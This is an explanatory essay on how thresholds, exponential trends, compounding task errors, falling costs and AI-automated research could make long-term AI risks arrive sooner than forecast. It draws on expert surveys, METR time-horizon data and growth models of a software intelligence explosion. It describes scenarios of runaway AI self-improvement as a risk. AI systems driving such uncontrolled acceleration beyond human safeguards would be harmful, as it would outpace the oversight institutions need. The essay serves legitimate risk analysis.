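# When the medium term becomes the present: how tipping points could bring long-term AI risks forward

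## The argument and its terms

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often divide its risks into near-term and long-term. Near-term risks come from systems already in use, and include breaches of privacy, biased algorithms and accidents with self-driving cars. Long-term risks come from systems that nobody has built yet, especially machines that match or surpass people across the whole range of intellectual work. Many researchers have treated the long-term risks as a problem for later decades. Proponents of the tipping-point argument reply that AI's capabilities, or the effects of those capabilities, may change fast once they pass some level, so a risk that people expected later could arrive before anyone has built safeguards against it.

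### The dispute over distant risks

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case for waiting. In a 2015 interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, he said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be real in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference the next year, though he did expect AI to take people's jobs.

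Ng made one claim about when human-level AI would arrive and a separate claim that even someone who cared about the problem would not yet know what to do about it. He based the claim about timing on translation systems, which had by then been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently, and that human-level AI would need ideas nobody had yet. The argument is weaker than it looks, because machines that learn differently from people might still match them.

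According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had a one-question survey sent to 193 fellows of AAAI, a scholarly society for AI. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything past 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. But the news site Inverse quoted him as calling the worry reasonable on a view of 50 or 100 years.

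The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied within weeks in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's main target, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had never claimed that superintelligence was close. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. They added that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell later gave Ng a similar answer in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), arguing that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger comes.

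Dafoe and Russell's reply works even if Etzioni's experts were right about the date, since they mostly left the date unchallenged and disputed what follows from it. The tipping-point argument is against the date itself, or against the assumption that people will have advance warning.

One passage in their reply does support that view. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. But this is a single case, and people remember it because Rutherford was proved wrong so quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, sets it beside an error in the opposite direction, the Nobel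 laureate Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such anecdotes show that experts misjudge dates, but not whether their predictions tend to be too early or too late.

### What near, medium and long term mean

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum gave the name "presentists" to people who want attention on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" to those who want it on radically transformative future AI. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) examined the neglected period in between and found that people distinguish "near" from "long" along six dimensions. The medium term falls somewhere between the two on each dimension.

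| Dimension | Near term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The earliest years | The latest years |
| Feasibility | Already feasible | Hardest to achieve |
| Certainty | Developers clearly can build it | Most speculative |
| Capability | Least capable | Most capable |
| Impact | Mildest effects on society | Most extreme effects |
| Urgency | Arguably the most urgent | Least urgent |

The parties to the dispute used different criteria. Ng argued from feasibility and certainty, and Etzioni from timing. Futurists tend to argue from capability and impact, as the mathematician I. J. Good did in the 1960s when he wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine could be the last invention people need ever make.

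Baum settled on a mixed definition. Near-term AI is AI that already exists, or that people are actively developing with a clear path to building and deploying it. Long-term AI is AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI needs some advance that nobody has made yet, but falls short of human-level general intelligence. Baum's example is an autonomous weapon that can tell combatants from civilians well enough to be acceptable. The AI of 2020 could not do that, but he thought medium-term AI might.

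Two of Baum's observations make the tipping-point argument possible. The first is that what counts as near, medium or long term can shift as time passes. Baum defined his terms from the vantage point of 2019 and 2020. A system that was six years off in 2020 is a present system in 2026, which is unsurprising by itself. The medium term becomes the present in an interesting sense only when an advance arrives well before people expected it. Any claim that this has happened therefore needs a record of who expected what by when.

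The second observation is that Baum's definition of long-term AI specifies what it can do but sets no date, so it could be built at any time. He noted that some of the AI researchers surveyed expected it quite soon. If the early estimates were right, it might appear within 25 years, which falls inside the period for which Etzioni had ruled it out. Baum was cautious about relying on those surveys because earlier predictions about AI had often been unreliable, and he suspected that there may be no experts on this subject.

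Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, did not think the labels were worth saving. They objected that the labels combine questions that have separate answers: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. They blamed this for part of the quarrel above. Etzioni attacked a claim about dates that Bostrom had not made, while the two actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today.

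The objection also applies to the tipping-point argument. A capability can come early while its effects come late, because people have to adopt the system before it changes much. The effects of ordinary AI can also last for generations, as Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested about inequality that current algorithms entrench. "The risk has arrived" may therefore mean either that a system able to do the damage exists or that the damage is happening. Much of the disagreement about whether the future came early is about which of these to count.

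If, as they object, extremity and capability are separate questions, then severe harm could come before human-level AI. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) defined the medium term with this in mind in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, a paper from a law-school project at UCLA. AI in their middle range stays largely under human control but works on a much greater scale, for instance by coordinating economic activity that markets now handle or taking over functions of the state. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, reported the stronger view of some long-term scholars that capabilities considerably below human level might already pose catastrophic risks. Anyone who accepts that view should not assume that the danger begins when human-level AI arrives. The view also gives near-term and long-term researchers a reason to read each other's work, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019)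 urged in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some serious AI risks require a level of capability that present systems lack.
2. People put off preparing for those risks because they expect that level only decades from now.
3. AI may reach that level, or the risk may become acute, with much less warning than they expect.
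4. Safeguards, laws and institutions take years to put in place.
5. So the risk may arrive before the preparations do.

Ng and Etzioni are good evidence for premise 2, at least as it stood a decade ago. Premise 4 is the ground on which Russell answered Ng. Most of the dispute is over premise 3, which comes in three strengths:

- **(a) Early arrival.** Progress is steady, and it reaches the risk sooner than people assumed. They misjudged the speed or the distance.
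- **(b) Threshold.** Progress is steady, but the risk stays near zero until capability crosses some line, and then appears abruptly.
- **(c) Break in the trend.** Progress itself jumps, or it speeds up, for example because AI systems take over part of the work of improving AI.

Early arrival is the most modest of these and the easiest to check, if forecasters recorded a date. Milestones that come before the forecast dates support it, provided the underlying trend is unchanged. Milestones that come on time or late count against it. A change in the forecasts themselves is weaker evidence. Shah and colleagues cite three surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The aggregate date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 13-year shift between the last two surveys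 shows that respondents' expectations were unstable, but it can't show that the new date is more accurate.

To test the threshold version, researchers need to measure the same systems' underlying ability and their success at the whole dangerous task (or the harm itself). The version holds up if ability climbs evenly while success goes from almost never to most of the time within a short span. It fails if success rises slowly over many years alongside ability, with plenty of visible partial failures on the way. An abrupt risk isn't necessarily an early one, since it can appear overnight in exactly the year that everyone predicted. But a threshold does remove the warning, because years without harm are then little evidence of how far off the harm is.

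A break in the trend would be the most alarming of the three, and it needs the most evidence. Showing one requires a measure with a long enough history to establish the old rate, and later readings that depart from that rate by more than noise. Some researchers worry that this version gets too much attention. University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* argues for studying the next 5 to 15 years, and against centring preparation on scenarios in which human-level AI arises suddenly. That advice is compatible with early arrival and with thresholds. Showing that AI progress contains no jumps would not refute the whole argument, because premise 3 needs only one of its versions to be true.

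### Jumps, bends and straight lines

Two terms help tell the versions apart. A *discontinuity* is a single step worth many years of progress at the previous rate. An *acceleration* is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, without any single large step. The invented scores below show the difference. All three series initially gain two points a year.

| Series | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Reaches 30 in |
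|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | Year 10 |
| Discontinuity | 10 | 12 | 14 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | Year 3 |
| Acceleration | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | Year 6 |

On a graph, the steady series is a straight line. The discontinuity is a line that jumps sixteen points in one year, eight years' worth at the old rate, and then resumes its old slope. The acceleration is a line that bends and then rises four points a year instead of two. An observer can spot the jump in year 3. The bend is much harder to see then, because the accelerating series is only two points above the steady one, and an ordinary measurement error could hide that gap. Being sure takes a few more years of readings, and by year 6 the score has already reached 30.

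Now suppose that some dangerous task needs a score of 30. On the steady line, nobody manages the task for nine years, and in year 10 it becomes possible. A count of successes would show a sudden jump, even though the score rises in a straight line throughout. This is the threshold version, and it involves no discontinuity or acceleration in the capability.

Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the scale of the axis. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. This growth curves steeply upwards on an ordinary scale, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. For quantities that grow like this, it makes sense to track the growth factor or the doubling time, and acceleration means that the doubling time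 gets shorter.

The horizontal axis has so far been time, but it can also be the inputs to AI, which are computation, data and research effort. *Continuity in inputs* means that capability rises smoothly as these inputs rise, even if it rises abruptly over time. Suppose each unit of input adds two points to a score. If developers increase their inputs from 7 units in year 2 to 15 in year 3, the score jumps from 14 to 30. That is a discontinuity over time, but a plot of score against inputs is still a straight line. Continuity in inputs would fail if a single extra unit had raised the score by the same 16 points.

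Shah and colleagues rely on this distinction. They think it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, and plausible that automated research will set off a runaway acceleration. They assume that general capabilities will not jump by a large amount while the inputs grow only gradually, but they explicitly assume no limit on how fast progress can be in calendar time. On this view, a developer can test safeguards on each model before building a somewhat stronger one, and so find mistaken assumptions as capabilities improve. If progress accelerates, there may be very little calendar time between tests.

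## How steady progress can cross a threshold

In the invented scores, an observer could have worked out years ahead when the steady series would reach 30. AI can progress just as steadily and still cross a threshold with less warning. Some relevant quantities double instead of rising by a fixed amount, small errors compound over long tasks, and a system can spread quickly once it costs less than people doing the same work.

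### Doubling towards a fixed line

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what a system can do by its *time horizon*. This is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A system with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Suppose a risk becomes serious once this horizon reaches 167 hours, roughly a working month. A system with a one-hour horizon is then 7.4 doublings away, because 2 to the power of 7.4 is about 167. The table gives the wait at three doubling times, all close to those researchers have reported for AI systems.

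| Doubling time | Wait from 1 hour to 167 hours | Horizon one year before the line |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.3 years | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 2.5 years | 21 hours |
| 89 days | 1.8 years | 10 hours |

Every month of error in the doubling time moves the arrival by 7.4 months. Someone who plans on seven months when the true figure is four will expect the risk almost two years too late. A mistake about the danger threshold shifts the date much less. If the danger really begins at two working months instead of one, it arrives one doubling later, which is four months at the middle rate and seven at the slowest. Disagreements about exactly how capable a dangerous system must be may therefore change the expected date by only a few months.

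Much of the surprise comes from mistaking doubling for a fixed increase. In the first seven months of the slowest case, the horizon grows from one hour to two. An observer who expected it to grow by one more hour every seven months would predict that it takes 97 years to reach the length the risk requires. Halfway through the actual wait, the horizon is still only 13 hours, or 8% of that length.

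*Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes the same point with an analogy about filling Lake Michigan. Someone adds water to the empty lakebed and doubles the amount every 18 months. After 60 years there is almost nothing to see, after 80 years the water is 40 feet deep, and five years later the lake is full. The commentary calls the analogy misleading, because exponential growth in a finite system can't go on forever and might not continue in AI even for a short time.

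A ceiling prevents the crossing only if it lies below the line, which is at 167 hours. Suppose the horizon follows an S-shaped curve, at first doubling every seven months and then levelling off towards 334 hours, twice the line. It still reaches the line, about seven months later than it would with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 160 hours, it never reaches the line. Two years in, the horizon is between 10 and 11 hours in both cases, so early measurements would do little to distinguish them.

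Brookings also judged in July 2025 that language models were no longer improving exponentially as they had in 2022 and 2023. This fits poorly with METR's measurements. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the time horizons of the best models as doubling every few months.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a system gets each one right with probability *p*, the errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. The system then completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. Over 100 steps, a system that gets 95% of its steps right completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% it completes the task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time, although all three systems would look close to perfect in a test of single steps.

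If *p* is the chance of completing each step, the system completes a task of *n* steps half the time when *p*ⁿ = 0.5. Solving for *n* gives ln 0.5 / ln *p*, which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. When *p* is close to 1, *n* is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves at a steady pace, the length of task the system can complete half the time doubles at the same pace.

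In the next table the error rate halves every year, starting from 8%.

| Year | Steps right | 100-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 96% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99% | 37% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 5 | 99.75% | 78% |

A test that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer can produce the same pattern. But the rise is less abrupt than people sometimes suggest. To go from completing 10% of tasks to completing 90%, a system has to cut its error rate by a factor of 22, or about four and a half halvings, whether the tasks are short or long. That takes 2.6 years if errors halve every seven months, and 1.5 years if they halve every four. This is fast for anyone who was thinking in decades, but it leaves time for many visible partial failures. The model better supports a threshold that a society could miss through inattention than one that appears overnight.

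The model also assumes that the system never repairs a mistake. Better recovery can lengthen the horizon even when the steps get no more accurate. If the system gets 99% of its steps right and catches 90% of its errors in time, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693. If it learns to catch 95% of its errors, that length doubles.

There is some evidence of such an improvement. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 model and 32 by another model. They concluded that models had become markedly better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had already failed. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions) still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. This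 small comparison of transcripts does not measure how much recovery lengthens the horizon.

### Whether errors strike at a constant rate

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of the model on METR's data. He measured tasks in minutes of human work instead of steps and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. Each agent then has a half-life, which is the length of task it completes half the time. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human one day, it has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two days.

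The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Across AI models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80% horizon at four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so the real gap tends to be wider than predicted.

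In Ord's model, the date also depends heavily on how reliable the AI must be at a task. With a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about one year after the 50% horizon does, the 99% horizon about four years after, and the 99.9% horizon about six years after. The same trend can therefore cross the threshold for one use several years before it crosses the threshold for another.

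The model didn't fit people well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed parts of a task. He also raised a more mundane possibility, that the data mixed people of different ability. Weaker people fail early and stronger ones remain, so the group's failure rate appears to drop even if each person's is constant.

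By 2026, according to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord had dropped the constant rate for AI agents too, and thought that an agent's failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that METR's curves can't show this for the same reason that the human curve couldn't, namely that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, its average success rate is 50% at 2.6 hours and 36% at 5.2 hours. A single constant rate would give 25% at 5.2 hours. The failure rate therefore seems to decline, although it is constant within each task.

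Repeated runs of the same task can test whether each task has its own constant failure rate. If it does, four one-hour runs are as risky as one four-hour run, so the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites a measurement by Merlet Echavarría that found it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Runs of the same task succeed together, or fail together, more often than they would if failure rates were constant.

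Zhao's own analysis of pairs of runs gives a similar result for the five frontier models in an older release of METR's data. Under assumptions that the data can't verify, it rules out a constant or declining failure rate for them. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even the clearer result from the older release has two possible explanations. Agents may become more error-prone as a task goes on, or the time a person needs may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to score an agent step by step or set the same task at several lengths. Zhao cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) as work of this kind, which uses a synthetic task.

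If failures do cluster in particular tasks, *p*ⁿ poorly describes any one of them. A system may fail a given task nearly every time and then, after one further improvement, succeed nearly every time. The average over many tasks would still rise gradually because this jump would come in different years for different tasks, so a smooth average offers little reassurance about a specific dangerous task.

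Clustering also makes retrying less useful. If attempts were independent, a hacker who could start again after every failure would need very little reliability, since a 5% chance per attempt would give a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. But Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, where independence would predict about 60%. An agent that has failed a task many times may be unable to do it.

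### When the machine costs less than the person

An AI capability can exist for a while before it is cheap enough to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Suppose an AI charges ten times a person's wage for some task and its price falls fivefold a year. It becomes cheaper than the person after about 1.4 years (ln 10 / ln 5). The price falls smoothly, but employers who pay that wage all have a reason to switch at about the same time. Where the wage is a tenth as high, this takes another 1.4 years, so an economy with many different wages would cross the threshold more gradually than a single occupation.

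Researchers disagree about how fast the price is falling. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and newer models often write many more tokens per task. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest posted price per token. Their data ran from April 2024 to November 2025, and they focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and about twelvefold a year on AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems.

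The central estimate was similar on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but it came from only 13 data points, and its interval was wide enough to include a rising price. This benchmark matters most for a comparison with wages, because fixing software is paid work, unlike answering exam questions.

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that costs were falling thirteenfold a year. This estimate also counts the tokens that models use, and covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. Costs fell fastest for new capabilities, dropping 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reached a given score and 32% a quarter (about fivefold a year) two years later. The figures assume that customers always switch to the cheapest model, and developers may have trained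 their models specifically for these tests.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale he built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year. Nearly all of the decline came in steps when new models entered the market, and this price did not fall in the last seven months.

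The next table shows what each estimate would mean for the task that starts at ten times the human wage.

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Wait | Range of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science | 5.3-fold | 1.4 years | 0.9 to 2.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7-fold | 0.9 years | 0.7 to 1.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software | 4.7-fold | 1.5 years | 0.7 years to never |
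| Epoch AI, five benchmarks | 13-fold | 0.9 years | – |
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years | 2.6 to 21 years |

Part of the gap arises because Zhu's index averages over the whole market, whereas one sufficiently cheap system is enough to cross a threshold. But even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other two estimates suggest. Among models in the top quarter of January 2025 capability, the lowest price per token dropped by about 57% a year.

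The price per completed task is what matters for a threshold, and Zhu's data don't show whether it fell. His three series differ even in direction, and every interval includes zero. He had only one token count for each model, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all the earlier months. The latest version of the paper withdraws the first version's per-task result. The other two estimates are therefore unrefuted, but they rely mostly on exam questions and puzzles, so the price trend for real work is still poorly known.

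The newest capabilities have meanwhile become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Redwood Research attributes the rise in inference costs to models taking on longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that current models do tasks at their 50% horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share hasn't increased as models improved. Because half the attempts fail, each success costs about 6%, plus the time of someone who can identify the failures. If the estimate is right, AI has already crossed the price threshold for many of the tasks it can do, and is limited by its ability rather than its price.

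### When the weakest skill sets the pace

All of these calculations track a single quantity, but most real work requires several inputs at once. Economists call inputs complements when more of one is worth little without the others. Suppose a job requires four skills, and a system manages three of them 99% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time. If the job fails whenever any skill does, the system completes it 19% of the time. Improving the three strong skills to 99.9% raises that only to 20%. On this objection, a rapidly improving average is misleading because the weakest skill limits how often the system can complete the job.

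The work that AI doesn't speed up also limits how much time it can save. Suppose a research project needs 90 days at a computer and then 10 days in a laboratory. An AI that does the computer work ten times faster cuts the project from 100 days to 19. One that does it a hundred times faster cuts it to 10.9 days, and even a much faster AI couldn't cut it below 10. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts a similar pattern in science, with anything physical probably advancing proportionally less than anything digital by 2030.

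A bottleneck keeps progress from crossing a threshold until something improves the slow part. A drug trial, for example, has to wait for patients to recover or relapse, and better reasoning does little to shorten that wait. But a bottleneck on beneficial uses may not apply to harmful ones. Someone who wants to cause damage can skip the safety trials and permits that slow a legitimate project, so even if AI is transforming an industry slowly, that isn't evidence that misuse will be slow too.

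If the slow part does improve, the final step is bigger because the improvement comes late. For example, if new laboratory equipment cut the 10 days to one, the project without AI would shorten from 100 days to 91, a barely noticeable change. After the hundredfold speed-up at the computer, the same equipment would shorten it from 10.9 days to 1.9, making the work almost six times faster. The earlier progress would have accumulated without much visible effect, as it does for an aeroplane whose range is still slightly too short to cross an ocean. Epoch AI notes that strong incentives and extra resources will push people to overcome such bottlenecks. A person can also supply the missing skill, in which case a person working with an AI reaches the threshold earlier than the AI alone.

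Current systems seem to lack something that general tests miss. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. According to the summary in *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If one weak skill, such as finding information that nobody has pointed out, accounts for most of the shortfall, a modest improvement in that skill could make the models employable quite suddenly. If they fall a little short on many skills, progress towards the standard is likely to be slower and easier to see. To tell these cases apart, testers would need to score each skill separately instead of giving only an overall pass or fail.

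## When AI speeds up AI research

The calculations so far took the rate of progress as given. But AI systems are software, and AI now helps write and test software, so a better system may help its developers build the next one sooner. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an intelligence ...".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that "unquestionably" is too strong. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and AI systems may need things they can't produce by thinking, such as chips or data. Either could make progress fizzle out even if AI did all the research. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the size of a few quantities, and a simple economic model shows which ones.

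### A growth law for research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work with a law of growth that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

For software, A is efficiency. A doubles when a program needs half as much computation to get the same result. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. I is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

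The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays constant, the growth rate of A halves each time A quadruples. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. As long as people do the research, growth slows unless their number keeps rising. In the long run, A grows r times as fast as research effort, where r = λ/β.

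Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the law gives:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and growth slows as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is larger, r is above 1 and every improvement raises the growth rate. A then reaches infinity at a definite date, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Software efficiency has a limit, so the model must fail by that date. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that software progress could accelerate in this way without any new hardware.

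### Just past the line

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling is faster by that factor. If λ − β is 0.1, each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 years in total. If λ − β is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the series takes two years with the same first doubling.

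| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings | Model diverges after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 13.9 years | never |
| 0 | the same | 10 years | never |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 50% shorter | 2.0 years | 2 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. Haggstrom, in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, writes that a growing number of insiders and independent experts think AI is nearing a tipping point, where this loop gathers momentum. In the model, a loop with r slightly above 1 looks much the same for years as a loop with r slightly below 1.

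They would also be hard to tell apart by measurement. With λ − β at 0.1, efficiency rises 59-fold in the first five years, against 32-fold for steady doubling, or an average of 2.3-fold a year instead of twofold. The published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in AI that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, which is too uncertain to reveal such a small difference. With λ − β at 1, the acceleration would be obvious by the second doubling, but efficiency in the model would become infinite only six months later.

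An abrupt change could instead come when AI takes over the research. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so r is 0.83, and AI suddenly multiplies the research effort by 100. Progress immediately becomes ten times faster. It then slows down, but each doubling takes only 7% longer than the last. If a doubling used to take a year, the next ten would take 1.4 years in total. An r below 1 therefore doesn't rule out a huge burst of progress. AI is more likely to take over research task by task, which would add the extra effort gradually and make the burst less sudden.

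Davidson and Houlden simulate this process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their results depend on the initial speed-up, r, how much extra parallel labour helps, and how far software is from its limits. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

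### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. Erdil and colleagues studied the open-source program Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They inferred its efficiency from its playing strength and measured research effort by the number of tests its programmers ran each day. They estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain to rule out 1. Estimated efficiency also jumped visibly in 2020, when the programmers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

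For four other kinds of software they had far less to go on.

| Field | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Each estimate relies on a single figure for the pace of improvement, averaged over a period of 4 to 21 years, and on a count of people who published papers in the field. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred the pace from another paper's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and from their own assumption that hardware doubled every two years.

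For the whole American economy, they estimated r at only about 0.25, but warned that the data give only weak evidence that more researchers raised productivity at all. Returns to research do seem higher in software than in the whole economy, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they are high enough for runaway progress. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, nevertheless uses a default value of 1.25, which it attributes to Erdil and colleagues.

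Even a reliable estimate of r would not be enough to determine the speed, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, and r is their ratio. The median estimates for computer vision are 1.41 for λ and 0.99 for β. If the first doubling took a year, the model would diverge after about four years. With λ at 0.39 and β at 0.27, r would be about the same, but the model would take more than 12 years to diverge. The data for computer vision can't distinguish these cases, since the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6.

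### Whether scarce computation stops the loop

AI researchers can't work out by pure thought which ideas will succeed. They have to run experiments, which need computation. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection as a standard economic formula, then replies to it. If K is the available computation and L the amount of research labour, both starting at 1, the pace of progress is [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ). The number ρ measures how well labour can replace computation. When ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling for any fixed amount of computation, however much labour is added. The next table shows how many times faster progress becomes with computation fixed.

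| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

Epoch AI, which raised the objection, cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, even unlimited superhuman researchers would make progress less than six times faster. This limit assumes that labour and computation have equal weight, and it would be lower if labour's weight were smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is also a third, the limit drops to 2.8 times.

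Forethought doubts that estimates from factory studies apply to AI research. The studies compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster too. And over longer periods, economies seem to adapt to whichever input is plentiful, which brings ρ closer to zero. Factories take years to reorganise in this way, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

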